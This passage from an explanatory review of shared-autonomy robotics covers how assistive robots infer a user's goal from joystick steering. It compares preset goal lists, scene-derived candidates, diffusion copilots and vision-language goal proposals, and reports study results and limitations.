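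In the sponge example, suppose the movement takes 10 steps in two dimensions, $\lambda$ is 1, and the robot measures detours in centimetres. The estimate is $10/45$, or 0.22, for the canteen and 0.15 for the cup, so the robot leaves the person in full control. For someone actually heading for the canteen, with a detour of only 3 cm, the estimate would be 2.5 and the robot would give 60% help.

When every estimate is low, the robot can ask for demonstrations of the new task, learn a cost function from them and add it to the list. Zurek and colleagues' tests included unlisted goals and an unlisted pouring movement. Their method outperformed earlier ones on unlisted tasks and did about as well on listed ones.

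However, the result depends on the units. If the designer measured cost in units of 10 cm and left $\lambda$ at 1, the canteen would score 1.9 and the robot would take almost half the control. A more serious weakness, which "none of these" shares, is that poor steering towards a listed goal looks the same as good steering towards an unlisted one. A person who needs the robot's help because of a tremor could therefore lose that help when the tremor makes them steer poorly.

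### Building the list from what is on the table

*GUIDER* (Kenny, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that can also make its own list of goals, with none preset. The system takes a colour and depth image from a camera on the robot's wrist, finds regions that stand out, removes everything within 1 to 3 cm of the table's surface, and keeps the regions that the gripper could grasp. It gives each remaining region an initial probability and updates it as the hand moves.

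The researchers tested GUIDER on recordings of one operator who used a joystick to make tea, fetch medicine and pack belongings into a bag. The true target was among the candidates in all 20 steps. GUIDER identified it after 3.7 seconds on average, 49.6 seconds before the operator first tried to grasp it, and its prediction was correct for 96.4% of the remaining time. The lowest figure was 67.4%, for one of three small, similar tea bags.

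The lead of almost 50 seconds is partly due to slow steering. The operator could see the table only through cameras and took between 23 and 96 seconds to attempt a grasp. In three steps, the right target already ranked first before the hand moved, so the image alone was enough to identify it. The operator also held the arm still for 10 seconds before each step while the system processed the image, which took 4.9 seconds on average.

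GUIDER did not control the robot in these tests, so they don't show whether its predictions would lead to better help. The researchers also adjusted the height threshold for each scenario. The system keeps its list of candidates until it next processes an image. If the person wants something the system has filtered out, such as a card lying flat on the table, that goal is again missing from the list.

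### Learning to help without a list

A robot does not need a list of goals if it learns directly which commands to correct. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presented an early system of this kind. Fu and colleagues describe such methods as training a copilot that corrects the person's commands according to a reward signal. The DQN system that BRACE outperformed is another example.

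More recent copilots use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic examples of their training data. *To the Noise and Back* (2023) trains one on demonstrations of good control. When the person gives a command, the system adds noise to it and then removes noise step by step, which moves the command closer to what the demonstrators did in similar situations. Adding more noise gives the robot a larger share of control, ranging from no noise, which leaves the command unchanged, to the maximum, where the model generates a new one.

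Suppose half the demonstrators pushed a block left at full speed, a command of −1, and half pushed it right, a command of +1. The person gives a weak command to the right, 0.3. The system adds noise to this command, and removing the noise moves the result to −1 or +1, whichever is closer. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the block goes left 7% of the time. A standard deviation of 1 corrects larger errors, but the block then goes left 38% of the time.

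The system showed this weakness in a block-pushing task with a green and a red zone. The demonstrations included both zones, and the copilot could push the block into the red one when the simulated pilot wanted the green one. In a simulated spacecraft landing, the copilot significantly reduced crashes and increased successful landings for every pilot except an expert. This kind of help is therefore most useful when the main problem is clumsy control, since avoiding a crash helps wherever the person wants to land.

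The copilot needs no reward signal or list of goals, but it needs demonstrations that cover the situations people get into. *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics* (2024) points out that a struggling pilot probably ends up in states that experts never visit, where the model has little data to rely on. *Adaptor* (2026) keeps a hidden intention in the model, but represents it as a learned variable instead of using a list of named goals. The system infers this variable from the person's movements, and the robot acts on it. Such a variable would be hard to show the person on a screen or ask them about.

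### Letting a language model propose the goals

*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses vision-language models to propose goals. While the person steers, one model lists plausible combinations of a skill and an object from the camera image, such as pouring into the pan. Another then picks one item from the list, based on recent images with an arrow showing the hand's movement. The system runs this choice several times in parallel. If enough of the answers agree, the robot proposes the goal aloud. If the person confirms it with a key press, the robot carries it out alone using one of eight programmed skills.

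Thirteen able-bodied people used CASPER on a mobile robot to pour pasta, move toys between rooms and open doors. Liu and colleagues compared it with direct teleoperation and with two systems that chose the target object by its distance from the hand. One of these systems used Bayes' rule to combine the distances over time. Both systems used CASPER's skill prediction, because otherwise they could only grasp.

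| | Successful tasks | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct teleoperation | 76.4% | 256.0 s |
| Closest object | 40.3% | 248.0 s |
| Bayes' rule with distances | 45.0% | 253.1 s |
| CASPER | 88.9% | 218.5 s |

Assistance with poor goal prediction was much worse than no assistance. In one example, the simpler predictors predicted that the pasta should be poured into a box of sweetener because the hand had moved closer to it, while CASPER predicted the pan. A Bayesian predictor could include in its prior that people rarely pour pasta into sweetener, so this example doesn't show that Bayes' rule is the wrong way to interpret movement. The language model may help mainly by supplying information about what people usually want.

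Agreement between several answers is only a rough measure of confidence, because copies of the same model can all make the same mistake. Using it still reduced wrong predictions in Liu and colleagues' tests, and they suggest conformal prediction as an improvement. Participants complained that the robot responded slowly and sometimes inferred the goal correctly but failed to carry it out.

Fu and colleagues combine the two approaches. A language model repeatedly proposes goals during the task, and the system uses Bayes' rule to update their probabilities from the joystick input. Each goal's prior is its share of the proposals. The system stops collecting proposals when no more than 5% of them are for goals proposed only once, because many one-off proposals would mean that other goals have probably not come up yet. If two of 40 proposals are one-offs, for example, it stops, drops those two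 and keeps the rest.

The robot gives no help if, for every goal, the person's push points more than 90 degrees away from the help it would give. This rule catches some missing goals, but often late. In the sponge example, the push is only 45 degrees from the direction of the canteen at first, and the rule would not apply until the hand had gone 30 cm. Limiting the robot's control is safer. The robot takes only 10% of the control, and only when one goal has a probability above 0.8, so the person can easily override a mistake.

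On tasks for which the robot had no programmed skills, people had to steer the whole way the first time. The system then wrote skills based on what they had done, and by the third attempt every participant succeeded. People spent less time steering than with direct teleoperation, but success rates and total times were about the same. CASPER did much worse in this study than in its own, perhaps partly because it ran on a different language model.

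In *I See What You Want*, Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) use no list of goals, even when predicting what the operator wants. They trained a vision-language model called VIM on robot recordings they had labelled with the current action, such as picking up an apple, and its purpose, such as putting the apple on a plate. From four moments of video and a note of what the robot has already done, VIM generates free-form descriptions of the action and its purpose. After the operator approves the purpose, another network carries out the rest of the task.

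When each of these free descriptions was compared with the 539 purposes in the test set, the correct purpose was among the ten closest matches 79% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the best of the other models on this measure. In five tasks on a real arm, with five trials each, operators spent 40% less time steering with VIM than with GPT-5.6 Luna. That didn't always make the task faster, because the network moved the arm more slowly than a skilled operator would.

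VIM seems to rely more on the scene than on the person's movements. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its descriptions of the purpose scored 0.78 at the start of an action, before there was any movement to interpret, and 0.85 near the end. Relying on the scene works well when it makes one purpose obvious, such as an egg next to an egg tray, but someone who wants to do something unusual with the egg has to express it through the joystick. The score also fell from 0.90 for actions and purposes in the training data to 0.72 for new ones. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that VIM has no calibrated measure of confidence, so the operator has to check every proposal.
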